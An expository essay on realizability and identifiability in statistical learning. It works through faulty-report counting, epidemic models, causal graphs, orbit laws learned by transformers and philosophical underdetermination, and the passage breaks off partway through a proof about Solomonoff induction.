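# Hypothesis classes that contain the truth but cannot single it out

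## Containing the truth and identifying it

In statistics and machine learning, a learner chooses an explanation of its data from a set of candidates called its hypothesis class. Whether it can find the true one depends on two conditions. Realizability means that the class contains the true hypothesis. Identifiability means that different hypotheses in the class give different probabilities to the data, so that unlimited data would single one out. A class can meet either condition without the other. If a false candidate predicts the same observations as the true one, the learner can have the true hypothesis in its class and never find it.

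Economists did much of the early work on identifiability. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) traces the textbook case to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve. The same problem arises wherever someone infers hidden things from visible ones, as is common in machine learning. In *Lessons from Identifiability for Understanding Large Language Models*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues argue that language models with nearly the same test loss (the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text) can behave markedly differently.

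### The two conditions

Both conditions are easiest to state for a Bayesian learner. It starts with a prior, which is a probability P(h) for each hypothesis h in the class. Each hypothesis has a likelihood P(D | h), the probability it gives to the data D. Bayes' rule turns these into a posterior, the learner's probability for h once the data are in:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here P(D) is the average of all the likelihoods, weighted by the prior.

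For a Bayesian learner, realizability means that the true hypothesis has prior probability above zero. Zero times any likelihood is zero, so no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. For a continuous parameter, realizability means that every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. Game theorists call this property a grain of truth, and a model that lacks it is misspecified. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that we should generally expect misspecification, because an agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment and so cannot hold an exact model of it.

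Identifiability depends only on the likelihoods. Each hypothesis h gives a distribution P_h over everything the learner could observe. The hypothesis class is identifiable if no two hypotheses have the same distribution. Two hypotheses with the same distribution are observationally equivalent, and the equivalence class of a hypothesis is the set of all hypotheses equivalent to it.

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps: inferring the distribution of the observations, then inferring the structure behind that distribution. An infinite sample completes the first step but does not help with the second. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, describe the same division as the difference between how to learn from data and what one can learn from them.

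### Counting events through faulty reports

Suppose an event happens in a fraction t of cases. Somebody files a yes-or-no report on every case, and each report is wrong with probability e, whichever way the truth lies and independently of the other reports. A "yes" is either a correct report of an event or a false alarm, so the rate of yes reports is

p = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

Suppose the rate is 0.3. That could result from t = 0.3 with perfect reporting (e = 0), t = 0.2 with e = 1/6, or t = 0.1 with e = 0.25. All three pairs lie on the curve t = (0.3 − e)/(1 − 2e), and any given sequence of reports has the same probability under every pair on the curve.

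An analyst of these reports faces two different kinds of uncertainty. One is sampling error. The standard error of the estimate of p is about 0.046 after 100 reports and below 0.0005 after a million. More reports also rule out any hypothesis that is off the curve. For example, t = 0.2 with perfect reporting predicts a yes rate of 0.2. If 30 of the first 100 reports are yes, the likelihood ratio of t = 0.3 to t = 0.2, both with perfect reporting, is about 17 to 1. If 300 of the first 1,000 are yes, the ratio is more than a trillion to 1.

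But the same thousand reports give no evidence against t = 0.2 with e = 1/6. More data of the same kind cannot reduce this other kind of uncertainty.

So p is identified, meaning that it has the same value under every hypothesis in the equivalence class, and t is not. Rothenberg's *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971) gives a general test based on the information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood responds to small changes in the parameters. Under weak regularity conditions, the parameters are locally identifiable (no equivalent values lie close by) if and only if the determinant of this matrix is not zero. For a single report, the matrix is the vector (1 − 2e, 1 − 2t) multiplied by its own transpose and divided by p(1 − p). A two-by-two matrix of that form always has determinant zero. Collecting n reports multiplies every entry by n, so the determinant is still zero.

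### Bayesian learning without identification

Write out Bayes' rule for two hypotheses and divide one equation by the other. P(D) cancels, leaving

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

If h₁ and h₂ are observationally equivalent, their likelihood ratio is 1 for any data, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however many reports arrive. An analyst who starts out thinking e = 1/6 nine times as likely as e = 0, with t to match in each case, will always think so. A colleague with the opposite prior who reads the same reports will never come to agree. Well-known results show that people who see the same endless evidence come to share their beliefs, but they assume that everyone knows how the signals depend on the truth, which here would mean knowing e. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016) shows that the conclusion is sensitive to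 that assumption.

Bayesians disagree about how much this matters, and San Martín and González (2010) collect their answers in *Bayesian identifiability*. Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", while Joseph Kadane held that "identification is a property of the likelihood function" and is the same for Bayesians as for everybody else. Both are partly right, because the posterior exists and one can calculate with it, but adding a prior does not help the data tell hypotheses apart. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior (one whose probabilities sum to one), but that there is no "Bayesian free lunch", because the data are uninformative about some quantities. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*,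 state the general result that, conditional on the identified part of the model, the prior and posterior for the rest are the same.

This is easy to miss in practice because beliefs about an unidentified quantity can still change a good deal. For example, an analyst might consider all values of t from 0 to 1 equally likely and, independently, all values of e from 0 to 0.25. Unlimited reports at a yes rate of 0.3 would lower the analyst's average for t from 0.5 to about 0.21, but could not narrow t beyond the range 0.1 to 0.3. The average for e would also rise, from 0.125 to about 0.139, even though nobody had checked any reports. This happens because errors pull every yes rate towards one half, so under this prior a rate of 0.3 is slightly more likely when errors are common. *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*, a paper on a family of macroeconomic models, warns that the posterior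 of an unidentified parameter may differ from its prior even when the priors on the parameters are independent. Checking whether the posterior keeps narrowing as data accumulate is therefore better than checking whether it differs from the prior.

The word "identified" can also mislead. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?*, a post on a statistics blog, counts a model as identified in the broadest sense if its posterior is proper. By that standard, the reporting model with this analyst's prior is identified, even though t is as uncertain as before.

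### Observations that separate the candidates

Manski (2026) says in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that these problems call for better data, since more data won't help. A separating observation has a different probability under hypotheses that the earlier data did not distinguish.

An audit of 20 reports can help distinguish an error rate e of 0 from one of 1/6, which a billion unchecked reports could not do. Suppose an auditor draws the 20 reports at random, compares each with what happened, and passes on only the number of errors, which is zero. The probability of that result is 1 if e = 0 and (5/6)^20, or about 0.026, if e = 1/6. The audit therefore favours e = 0 by a factor of (6/5)^20, or about 38 to 1. An analyst who had put the odds on e = 0 at 1 to 9 now puts them at a little over 4 to 1, a probability of about 0.81.

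Twenty correct reports do not show that e is exactly zero. If the error rate were one in a hundred, all twenty would still be correct about 82 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the audited reports resemble the others. If the reporters knew which cases the auditor would check and took more care with them, twenty correct reports would be weak evidence about the rest.

The error rate e can also be estimated without checking any report against the truth, by having two independent reporters cover each case. They disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is zero for perfect reporters, about 0.28 when e = 1/6 and 0.375 when e = 0.25. A long run of double reports would therefore reveal e, except that error rates of e and 1 − e produce the same disagreement. For example, t = 0.2 with e = 1/6 fits the reports exactly as well as t = 0.8 with e = 5/6, in which the reporters are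 usually wrong. The parameters are therefore locally identified but not globally. Assuming that reporters are right more often than not rules out the second solution. Assuming that their errors are independent is riskier, because two reporters who fall for the same false appearance will agree with each other and both be wrong.

Without a separating observation, the choice between hypotheses has to rest on something other than the data. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits equally well, and for a Bayesian it is the prior. Many scientists would choose the simpler hypothesis, which is presumably e = 0. Manski objects that he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He also cites a more careful defence by Tom Sterkenburg, who uses statistical learning theory to justify a preference for simplicity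 without assuming that the truth is simple. It is hard to see how that argument could help here, because a guarantee about prediction error can't favour one of two hypotheses that make identical predictions.

The choice starts to matter when conditions change, because hypotheses that made the same predictions before can then make different ones. If the office replaces its reporters with perfect ones, the three pairs that all predicted a yes rate of 0.3 will predict 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This is an example of distribution shift, a change between the situations a system learned from and those in which it is used.

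### Partial identification

Data can narrow the possible values of t even when they cannot identify it. Even if e could be anything from 0 to 1, a yes rate of 0.3 rules out every t strictly between 0.3 and 0.7. If the analyst knows that e is between 0 and 0.25, then t is between 0.1 and 0.3. This is called partial identification, which means that unlimited data narrow the answer to a set with more than one member. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, complained that researchers had treated identification as all or nothing and so added whatever assumptions they needed to get a single number. He proposed starting with the set that the data alone support, then asking how much each added assumption shrinks it.

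Such bounds are available surprisingly often. Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, treats the general problem behind the reporting example, where the data put some cases in the wrong category. Manski and Horowitz (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, show that the error models of robust statistics often allow bounds on unidentified quantities. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) computed such bounds for early COVID-19, when the accuracy of the tests was uncertain, and found that some of the bolder guesses at the time were already inconsistent with credible bounds.

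Missing data yield the simplest bounds. The yes rate p was identified only because every case produced a report. Suppose instead that a tenth of cases produce no report, and that 30 percent of the reports that arrive are yes. The overall rate is 0.27 if every missing report would have been a no, and 0.37 if every one would have been a yes. The width of this interval equals the share of reports that are missing, so a larger sample with the same share missing doesn't narrow it. Assuming that the missing cases have the same yes rate as the others gives an overall rate of 0.3, but the reports that arrived can't confirm that assumption.

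Bounds from several sources can also be combined. In Manski's example, three clinicians' records put the probability that a patient survives at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the true probability is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three intervals, and therefore between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest of the three intervals does not affect this result, and the widest sets its lower end.

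Each narrowing depends on an assumption. Manski calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference.

### Four combinations

Realizability and identifiability can each hold or fail, and the reporting example covers all four cases. Throughout the table, the true values are t = 0.2 and e = 1/6, and the analyst has unlimited reports with a yes rate of 0.3. Only the analyst's assumption about e changes.

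| Assumption about e | Realizable | Identifiable | Conclusion about t |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1/6 | yes | yes | 0.2, which is correct |
| e between 0 and 0.25 | yes | no | 0.1 to 0.3, which includes the truth |
| e = 0 | no | yes | 0.3, which is wrong |
| e between 0 and 0.1 | no | no | 0.25 to 0.3, which excludes the truth |

The assumption that e = 0 deserves the most suspicion, because it gives a single exact answer and the analyst grows more confident in it with every batch of reports. In *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, Ellis and Spiegler (2024) model how a research community learns when it relies on such assumptions, and they find that long-run beliefs can show "false certitude". Assuming that e is between 0 and 0.1 is less blatant but no better, since the interval looks cautious but still misses the truth.

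The reports would not reveal either mistake, because both classes contain hypotheses that predict the yes rate perfectly. "The truth is in the prior" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the prior includes the true account of what is going on, or only that it includes some hypothesis with the right distribution over the data. The convergence theorems for Bayesian prediction require only the right distribution, but estimating t requires the true account.

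The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Embedded World-Models* points out that a Bayesian learner whose class doesn't contain the truth still predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, but its estimates of hidden quantities may be bad and its posterior may oscillate forever. For example, suppose reporting is perfect and the analyst considers only t = 0.4 and t = 0.6, when the truth is 0.5. Every yes multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5, and every no divides them by 1.5. Since yes and no are equally likely, the odds never settle, and the analyst becomes nearly certain of 0.6, then nearly certain of 0.4, over and over. This class is identifiable, because 0.4 and 0.6 predict different data, but it doesn't contain the truth.

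### Decisions that need less than the truth

Many decisions depend only on quantities the data identify. If each yes report takes a clerk an hour to process, an office with 10,000 cases needs 3,000 hours of work, whichever pair on the curve is true.

The office can sometimes also make a decision that depends on t without knowing its value. Suppose a prevention scheme costs c per case and would stop every event, and stopping an event is worth 1. The scheme's net gain is then t − c per case. If t is between 0.1 and 0.3 and c is 0.05, the gain is positive under every remaining hypothesis, so the office can adopt the scheme.

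At a cost of 0.15 the gain could be anything from −0.05 to 0.15, so whether to adopt the scheme depends on the decision rule. Manski sets out the main candidates. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case, which here means declining the scheme, because adopting it could lose 0.05. The minimax-regret rule compares each option with the best choice in hindsight and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Adopting the scheme falls short by at most 0.05 and declining it by as much as 0.15, so this rule favours adoption. If the office can choose to cover only some of its cases, the minimax-regret choice is to cover three quarters of them, which caps the shortfall at 0.0375.

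A Bayesian would average over the prior instead. The analyst whose average for t settled at about 0.21 would adopt the scheme. A colleague whose prior puts nine tenths of the weight on t = 0.1 and the rest on t = 0.3 has an average of 0.12 and would decline it. Further reports of the same kind will never make the two agree, though a large enough audit would.

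## Scientific models of epidemics, causes and orbits

An office that counts events from faulty yes-or-no reports has little information, because the reports are unrelated to one another. Scientific data usually have more structure. An epidemic speeds up and slows down, a causal system responds when someone interferes with it, and a planet moves through different parts of space. Any of these can help researchers distinguish hypotheses that would fit a simpler record equally well, and researchers can often check in advance whether it will.

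### What early case counts fix

The simplest common model of an epidemic, SIR, divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered. Write s and i for the shares of the population that are susceptible and infectious, b for the transmission rate and g for the recovery rate. Then

s′ = −b·s·i

i′ = b·s·i − g·i

where a prime marks the rate of change per day. An infection lasts 1/g days on average. The basic reproduction number R0 = b/g is the number of people one case infects when everybody is susceptible, and the epidemic shrinks once more than 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune.

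Suppose doctors report a share c of infections. Early on nearly everyone is susceptible, so reported cases follow c·I0·exp((b − g)t), where I0 is the number infected at the start. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, which determines only c·I0, from its height at t = 0, and b − g, from its slope.

If cases grow by 0.1 a day, a recovery rate of 0.2 implies b = 0.3 and R0 = 1.5, while a recovery rate of 0.1 implies b = 0.2 and R0 = 2. Both epidemics produce the same early counts, but the first starts to shrink when 33 percent of people are immune and the second when 50 percent are. The early counts also don't determine what share of infections is reported, so a hundred reported cases could mean a hundred infections or a thousand.

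### A test for structural identifiability

Bellman and Åström introduced structural identifiability in 1970. It is ordinary identifiability for a system that changes over time, assuming one can observe the output continuously and without noise.

One way to test whether data can determine a model's parameters is to eliminate the unobserved variables from its equations and see which parameters remain. Let y = c·i be the reported infectious share of the population, where i is the true share and c is the fraction of infectious people who are reported.

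1. Divide the equation for i′ by i. Since y is a fixed multiple of i, this gives y′/y = b·s − g.
2. Differentiate both sides and replace s′ with −b·s·i. This gives (y′/y)′ = −b²·s·i.
3. Step 1 implies b·s = y′/y + g, and the definition of y implies i = y/c. Substituting both gives (y′/y)′ = −(b/c)·y′ − (bg/c)·y.
4. Only y and its derivatives are left, so perfect data fix the two coefficients, b/c and bg/c. Dividing one by the other gives g. Step 1 at time zero then gives b·s₀, where s₀ is the share susceptible at the start.

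The data therefore identify g, b/c and b·s₀, but not b, c or s₀ separately. Doubling b and c while halving s₀ leaves the reported data unchanged. According to *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl*, this approach, differential algebra, is the most widely used of several.

Step 4 works only if y and y′ are not proportional to each other, because otherwise the two terms merge and their coefficients cannot be told apart. In pure exponential growth they are proportional, which is why the early counts were not enough to determine even g. Kubik, Ivorra and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models*, explicitly assume this kind of independence in their method and criticize earlier work for often lacking a full argument for the step.

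Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, prove the corresponding theorem for an epidemic in which some people are immune from the start. In their main example 30 percent are immune, doctors report 40 percent of infections, and R0 is 1.9. By their theorem, an epidemic with no prior immunity, 28 percent reporting and an R0 of 1.33 would produce exactly the same reported cases. (The paper prints 24 percent and 1.14 for this second epidemic, which doesn't satisfy its own theorem.)

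In both epidemics, cases peak on the same day, after doctors have reported infections in about 7 percent of the population, so a hospital planning for reported cases does not need to know which account is true. The difference matters for estimating how deadly the disease is, since the second account implies 43 percent more infections for the same number of deaths. It also matters to a neighbouring country with no prior immunity, which needs to know R0 itself.

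Adding a complication to a model can make it easier to identify. Kubik and colleagues show that if recovered people gradually lose their immunity, reported cases alone identify all the parameters and the starting state. In the plain SIR model, one can rescale the numbers of susceptible and infectious people without affecting anything else. This is no longer possible when recovered people return to the susceptible group, because the rate of return depends on the number of recovered people, and the three groups must add up to the whole population.

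Sometimes a test leaves a few isolated solutions. *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* (2026) adds a latent stage between infection and infectiousness, and finds that the data determine the sum and the product of the rates of leaving the latent stage and of recovering. If the number initially susceptible is unknown, three days of latency and seven of infectiousness can fit the data as well as seven days of latency and three of infectiousness. Doctors can usually tell which is right from observing patients.

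### Practical identifiability

A model that passes the structural test may still be hard to identify from real data. Suppose everyone starts out susceptible and doctors report every infection. The two epidemics that grew at 0.1 a day are now structurally distinguishable, because their growth slows at different speeds as susceptible people run out. But when 1 percent of the population has caught the disease, they are growing at 0.097 and 0.098 a day, a difference too small for any health ministry to detect. The difference is much easier to detect at 20 percent, when the rates are 0.04 and 0.06, but by then the epidemic is well underway.

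*Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024) defines a parameter as practically identifiable if its estimate has a finite confidence interval. In 2009, Raue and colleagues proposed using the profile likelihood to check practical identifiability. The analyst fixes one parameter at some value, adjusts all the others to best fit the data, and records the likelihood. Repeating this over a range of values produces a curve.

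If the curve is perfectly flat, other parameters can fully compensate for any change in this one, which indicates a structural problem that more or better data cannot fix. If the curve has a peak but flattens out on one side before the log-likelihood has dropped by about 1.92, the data give a best estimate but no 95 percent bound in that direction. More or better data can fix this problem. The 95 percent interval is finite only if the curve falls past that threshold on both sides.

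The quantities people care about can sometimes be well determined even when a model's parameters are not. *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* (2020) examines a model with unobserved groups of people. Depending on the setting, the data determine both the parameters and the sizes of these groups well, only the parameters, only the sizes, or neither.

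### Later data and antibody surveys

*A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (Trejo and Hengartner, 2020) shows that the transmission rate b and the reported share c both become identifiable as the epidemic slows, provided that the typical course of recovery is known and doctors report a constant share of infections. This is because the slowdown depends on how many people have really had the disease. Ignoring under-reporting does little harm early on, since c does not affect the slope. Later, it leads the analyst to overestimate how many people are still susceptible, and so to explain the slowdown by a transmission rate that is too low.

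Their method, applied to eight countries in the Americas up to May 2021, implied that 40 to 60 percent of infections went unobserved in most of them. These figures are reliable only if the model correctly explains why the epidemic slowed. New infections also slow when people stay at home, even if nobody has become immune. If the hypothesis class leaves out such changes in behaviour, the later data will give a precise but wrong estimate of c.

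An antibody survey is safer because it measures a missing quantity directly. Bergström and colleagues prove that knowing any one of b, c and the initially immune share lets one recover the other two. In their example, suppose a survey of 1,000 random people before the outbreak finds 300 immune, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 27 to 33 percent for the immune share. Since the case data fix b·s₀ at 1.33, R0 is then between about 1.83 and 1.98, which rules out 1.33. The survey needs an accurate antibody test, or the problem of faulty reports returns.

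### Causes that produce the same correlations

Researchers can usually tell competing epidemic models apart by waiting until the growth in cases slows. Causal questions can be harder, because unlimited passive observation may not determine even the direction of an effect.

Suppose X and Y each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. X might cause Y, with Y = 0.6X + noise; Y might cause X, with X = 0.6Y + noise; or a third factor might cause both. If all the noise is Gaussian (follows the bell curve), all three models give exactly the same joint distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example: violent video games might make children aggressive, aggressive children might like violent games, or bullying might lead to both.

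Anyone who merely observes that X is 2 should expect Y to be 1.2, whichever model is true. The models disagree about what happens when somebody sets X to 2 from outside:

| Source of the correlation | Mean of Y after setting X to 2 | Mean of X after setting Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.2 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 0 | 1.2 |
| A third factor causes both | 0 | 0 |

With more variables, passive data can determine some causal directions. Statisticians draw a causal model as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The skeleton of a graph is the graph without its arrowheads. A v-structure consists of two arrows pointing into the same variable from two variables that have no arrow between them. Graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same statistical independences among the variables. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if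 they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures, a theorem from Verma and Pearl's *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (1990), as stated in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026).

Suppose two unrelated diseases both cause fever, forming a v-structure. In the general population the diseases are uncorrelated, but among people with a fever, ruling out one makes the other more likely. The arrows along the same skeleton (first disease, fever, second disease) could instead form either of two chains or a common cause. In all three of these graphs, the outer variables are correlated until one holds the middle variable fixed. Data can therefore be used to distinguish the v-structure from the other three graphs, but not to distinguish those three from one another.

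The 25 possible graphs for three variables fall into 11 equivalence classes. Algorithms that learn causal structure from passive data therefore usually return a partly directed graph, with arrowheads only where every graph in the class has them. *Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) points out that equivalent models may give the same answers to only some questions about which variables are upstream of which, and that their equations can be entirely different. All of this assumes that the graph includes every common cause. If an important one is missing, the true graph is not in the hypothesis class, and an arrow may be wrong even if every remaining candidate has it.

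Experiments shrink the equivalence classes, and *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) extends the theorem to show by how much. The paper represents an intervention as an extra variable with an arrow into whatever the experimenter changes. If X causes Y, intervening on X gives a chain from the intervention to X to Y. If Y causes X, the arrows from the intervention and from Y meet at X and form a v-structure. The two graphs, which were equivalent before the experiment, can therefore be told apart.

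When experiments are impossible, stronger assumptions can also identify the direction of causation. Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that direction is identifiable in linear models without hidden common causes if the noise is independent and not Gaussian. Suppose X causes Y as before, but X and the noise are each spread evenly over a limited range. Then Y scatters equally widely around 0.6X at every value of X, but the scatter of X varies with Y. The largest possible Y can only occur with the largest possible X, so X has no scatter there, whereas a middling Y is compatible with any X. With Gaussian variables, the scatter is even in both directions, so this asymmetry disappears. Data can show that the noise isn't Gaussian, but the conclusion about direction also depends on the linear form and the absence of hidden common causes, which are harder to check.

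### Orbits that fit more than one law

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity, which weakens with the square of distance, with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. In units where both forces cause an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1, an object that starts at distance 1 and moves sideways at speed 1 will follow the same circle at the same pace under either law. Even a perfect recording of the orbit, however long, therefore does not change the odds between the two laws.

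Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 distinguishes the laws, because gravity then gives it an acceleration of 0.25 and the spring gives it 2. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted distances differ by about 0.138. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, measuring one release leads to the wrong law about 25 percent of the time, and averaging ten releases reduces this to about 1.5 percent.

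Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, tested both conditions for learning the truth in a single set of experiments. They varied one setting in a small model of the atmosphere, keeping its equations the same, so that the system would sit still, cycle or behave chaotically. They then used two algorithms to try to recover the equations, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the algorithms found the right terms and coefficients.

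When the system was motionless, the score never rose above 0.25, whether the algorithms had 20 data points or 10,000. Supplying only the correct terms as candidates still gave scores of 0 and 0.49, because the class contained many combinations of those terms that fit a motionless system, as well as the true one. With chaotic behaviour or wide cycles, supplying only the correct terms gave scores of at least 0.98. Gallo and colleagues also removed every correct term from the candidates. Scores fell to 0.16 or below, yet on two of five narrow cycles one algorithm still predicted unseen data perfectly. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the right equation, or even that the right equation was among its options.

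### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used for language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions on systems it had not seen.

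They then gave the network further training on small new tasks and studied how it extrapolated. In one test, they created 100 datasets whose answers were simple functions of the true masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones. In another, they gave it 1 percent of the true force vectors in our solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did badly.

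Finally, they trained it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 systems, and used a program to search for a formula that summarised its answers. On five samples the program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. Three didn't include distance, and in one of those force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). A simple method given the true physical state led to the correct law all five times. Three general-purpose language models of the time also mostly failed at a smaller version of the task, though their instructions did not identify the numbers as forces.

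Non-identification could explain part of this failure. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass cancels out of its acceleration. Vafa and colleagues also left out the pull of planets on one another, so a planet's mass has little or no effect on its orbit. A network trained on such orbits cannot learn the mass, whereas the comparison method received it as an input. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) deliberately uses the same effect in a simulated universe where two charges affect motion only through their product. Charges of 2 and 6 produce exactly the same paths as charges of 3 and 4.

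But the missing mass cannot explain everything. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies of similar mass orbiting their common centre. Those orbits do reveal the masses, because the ratio of the bodies' distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the total. The network still produced a false law, in which force falls off exponentially. Elliptical orbits also do not leave the form of the law open as circular ones do, because a planet on an ellipse passes through a range of distances and its path gives its acceleration at each one.

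That points to inductive bias, and Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, provide the best evidence for it. They trained transformers on simulated elliptical orbits and varied only how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, simple linear readouts of the network's internal activity recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The first network seems to fit a curve and continue it, as Kepler might have, and the second to work out a force and apply it, as Newton would. The curve-fitting network also predicted better, because a long record averages out noise, so selecting for accurate prediction would have favoured it over the network that worked out forces.

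Liu and colleagues made the Newtonian solution easier to reach than in the original experiment by giving every sun the same mass, so that two positions were enough to determine the next. In the original, Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass tenfold, so a network needed at least three positions to measure the acceleration. Their network also received positions rounded to a grid with cells about 0.014 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Over one week, the Sun's pull bends the Earth's path by about one cell, and the path of a planet ten times as far away by about a hundredth of a cell. The force was detectable over a long stretch of orbit but barely visible from one week to the next, which is another reason for a network to fit ellipses.

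Although the orbits mostly determine the law of acceleration, good prediction doesn't determine what a network computes internally. This is a general difficulty in explaining trained networks. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained a move-predicting network to reconstruct the board, and it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. Two boards with the same legal moves are equivalent for predicting the next move, though their legal moves can differ several moves later.

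### Rival theories and unconceived ones

Philosophers of science have long debated whether evidence could fail to decide between whole theories, as it does between the two force laws. They call this problem underdetermination, and Bas van Fraassen's standard example also comes from Newton. Newton believed that the universe was at rest, but his theory makes the same predictions if everything is moving together at a constant speed in some direction, so no observation could reveal the speed. When rival theories are empirically equivalent in this way, observations alone cannot identify the true one.

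One reply is to take no view on whatever doesn't affect a theory's predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a sensible Newtonian can do this with absolute speed and keep the rest of the theory. In statistical terms, the Newtonian believes the identified quantities, such as the motions of bodies relative to one another. This works well when rival theories differ by one assumption that doesn't affect their predictions, but less well when they disagree about what exists. John Earman gives an example of the second case, a version of Newtonian physics that replaces the gravitational field with curved spacetime.

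Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin give two further replies. First, equivalence may be temporary, because new instruments and background knowledge change what a theory predicts and what people can observe. Second, theories with the same consequences can have different support, for instance if only one of them follows from a broader theory that other evidence confirms. For a Bayesian, that evidence would raise the theory's prior probability. Neither reply guarantees that an observation will separate the theories in a particular case, but they show that equivalence on today's data is a weak reason for permanent doubt.

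Many philosophers also doubt that serious equivalents are common. One can always construct a rival to a theory by claiming that it is false but that everything will look as if it were true. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, regards this as ordinary scepticism, which threatens every belief equally. Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, also objects to counting a list of a theory's observable consequences as a rival, because the list offers no other explanation for them. Philip Kitcher demands "give us a rival explanation" and sees no reason to give up a good theory until somebody does.

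Stanford's own argument is about rival theories that nobody has thought of. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way and looked for a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. General relativity later explained the orbit, which no arrangement of planets under Newton's law would have done. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly been in this position. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, and the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's, but at each stage nobody had yet thought of the later theory.

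Even when the best available theory fits well, the truth may be an alternative that nobody has conceived, so the hypothesis class may not contain it and realizability may fail. Kitcher's reply does not help, because it asks for a specific rival and nobody can state one that is still unconceived.

Realists have other answers. Michael Devitt argued in 2011 that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of earlier centuries are a poor guide to the present. Stanford accepts that his historical evidence is fallible. Another answer is that successful theories are usually right about something that later theories keep. Newton's law is still an excellent approximation for most orbits, even though gravity turned out not to be the kind of force he described. Stanford objects that people pick out the surviving parts with hindsight. A physicist in 1850 would have had little reason to expect that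 later physicists would keep using the equations after giving up the force.

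## A Bayesian predictor whose prior includes the true process

A learner can avoid leaving out the truth by considering almost every hypothesis. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a Bayesian predictor whose prior includes every process a computer program could generate, even those no scientist has thought of. Processes with shorter programs get more prior weight. The predictions are uncomputable, so nobody can run the predictor exactly, but its mathematics show how much a learner gains from having the truth in its prior.

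### The bound on total error

Suppose a predictor sees a sequence of symbols one at a time and gives a probability to each possible next symbol. Every hypothesis ν gives a probability ν(x) to each finite string x. The predictor's own probability for x is the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν · ν(x)

where w_ν is the prior weight of ν. Let μ be the true process, and suppose it is in the class with weight w. Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter proved that the predictor's total error is then limited. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, set out the ingredients of the proof:

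1. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w·μ(x). So ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every string x.
2. It follows that ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w). The average of the left side over strings that μ generates is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is therefore at most ln(1/w), however long the strings are.
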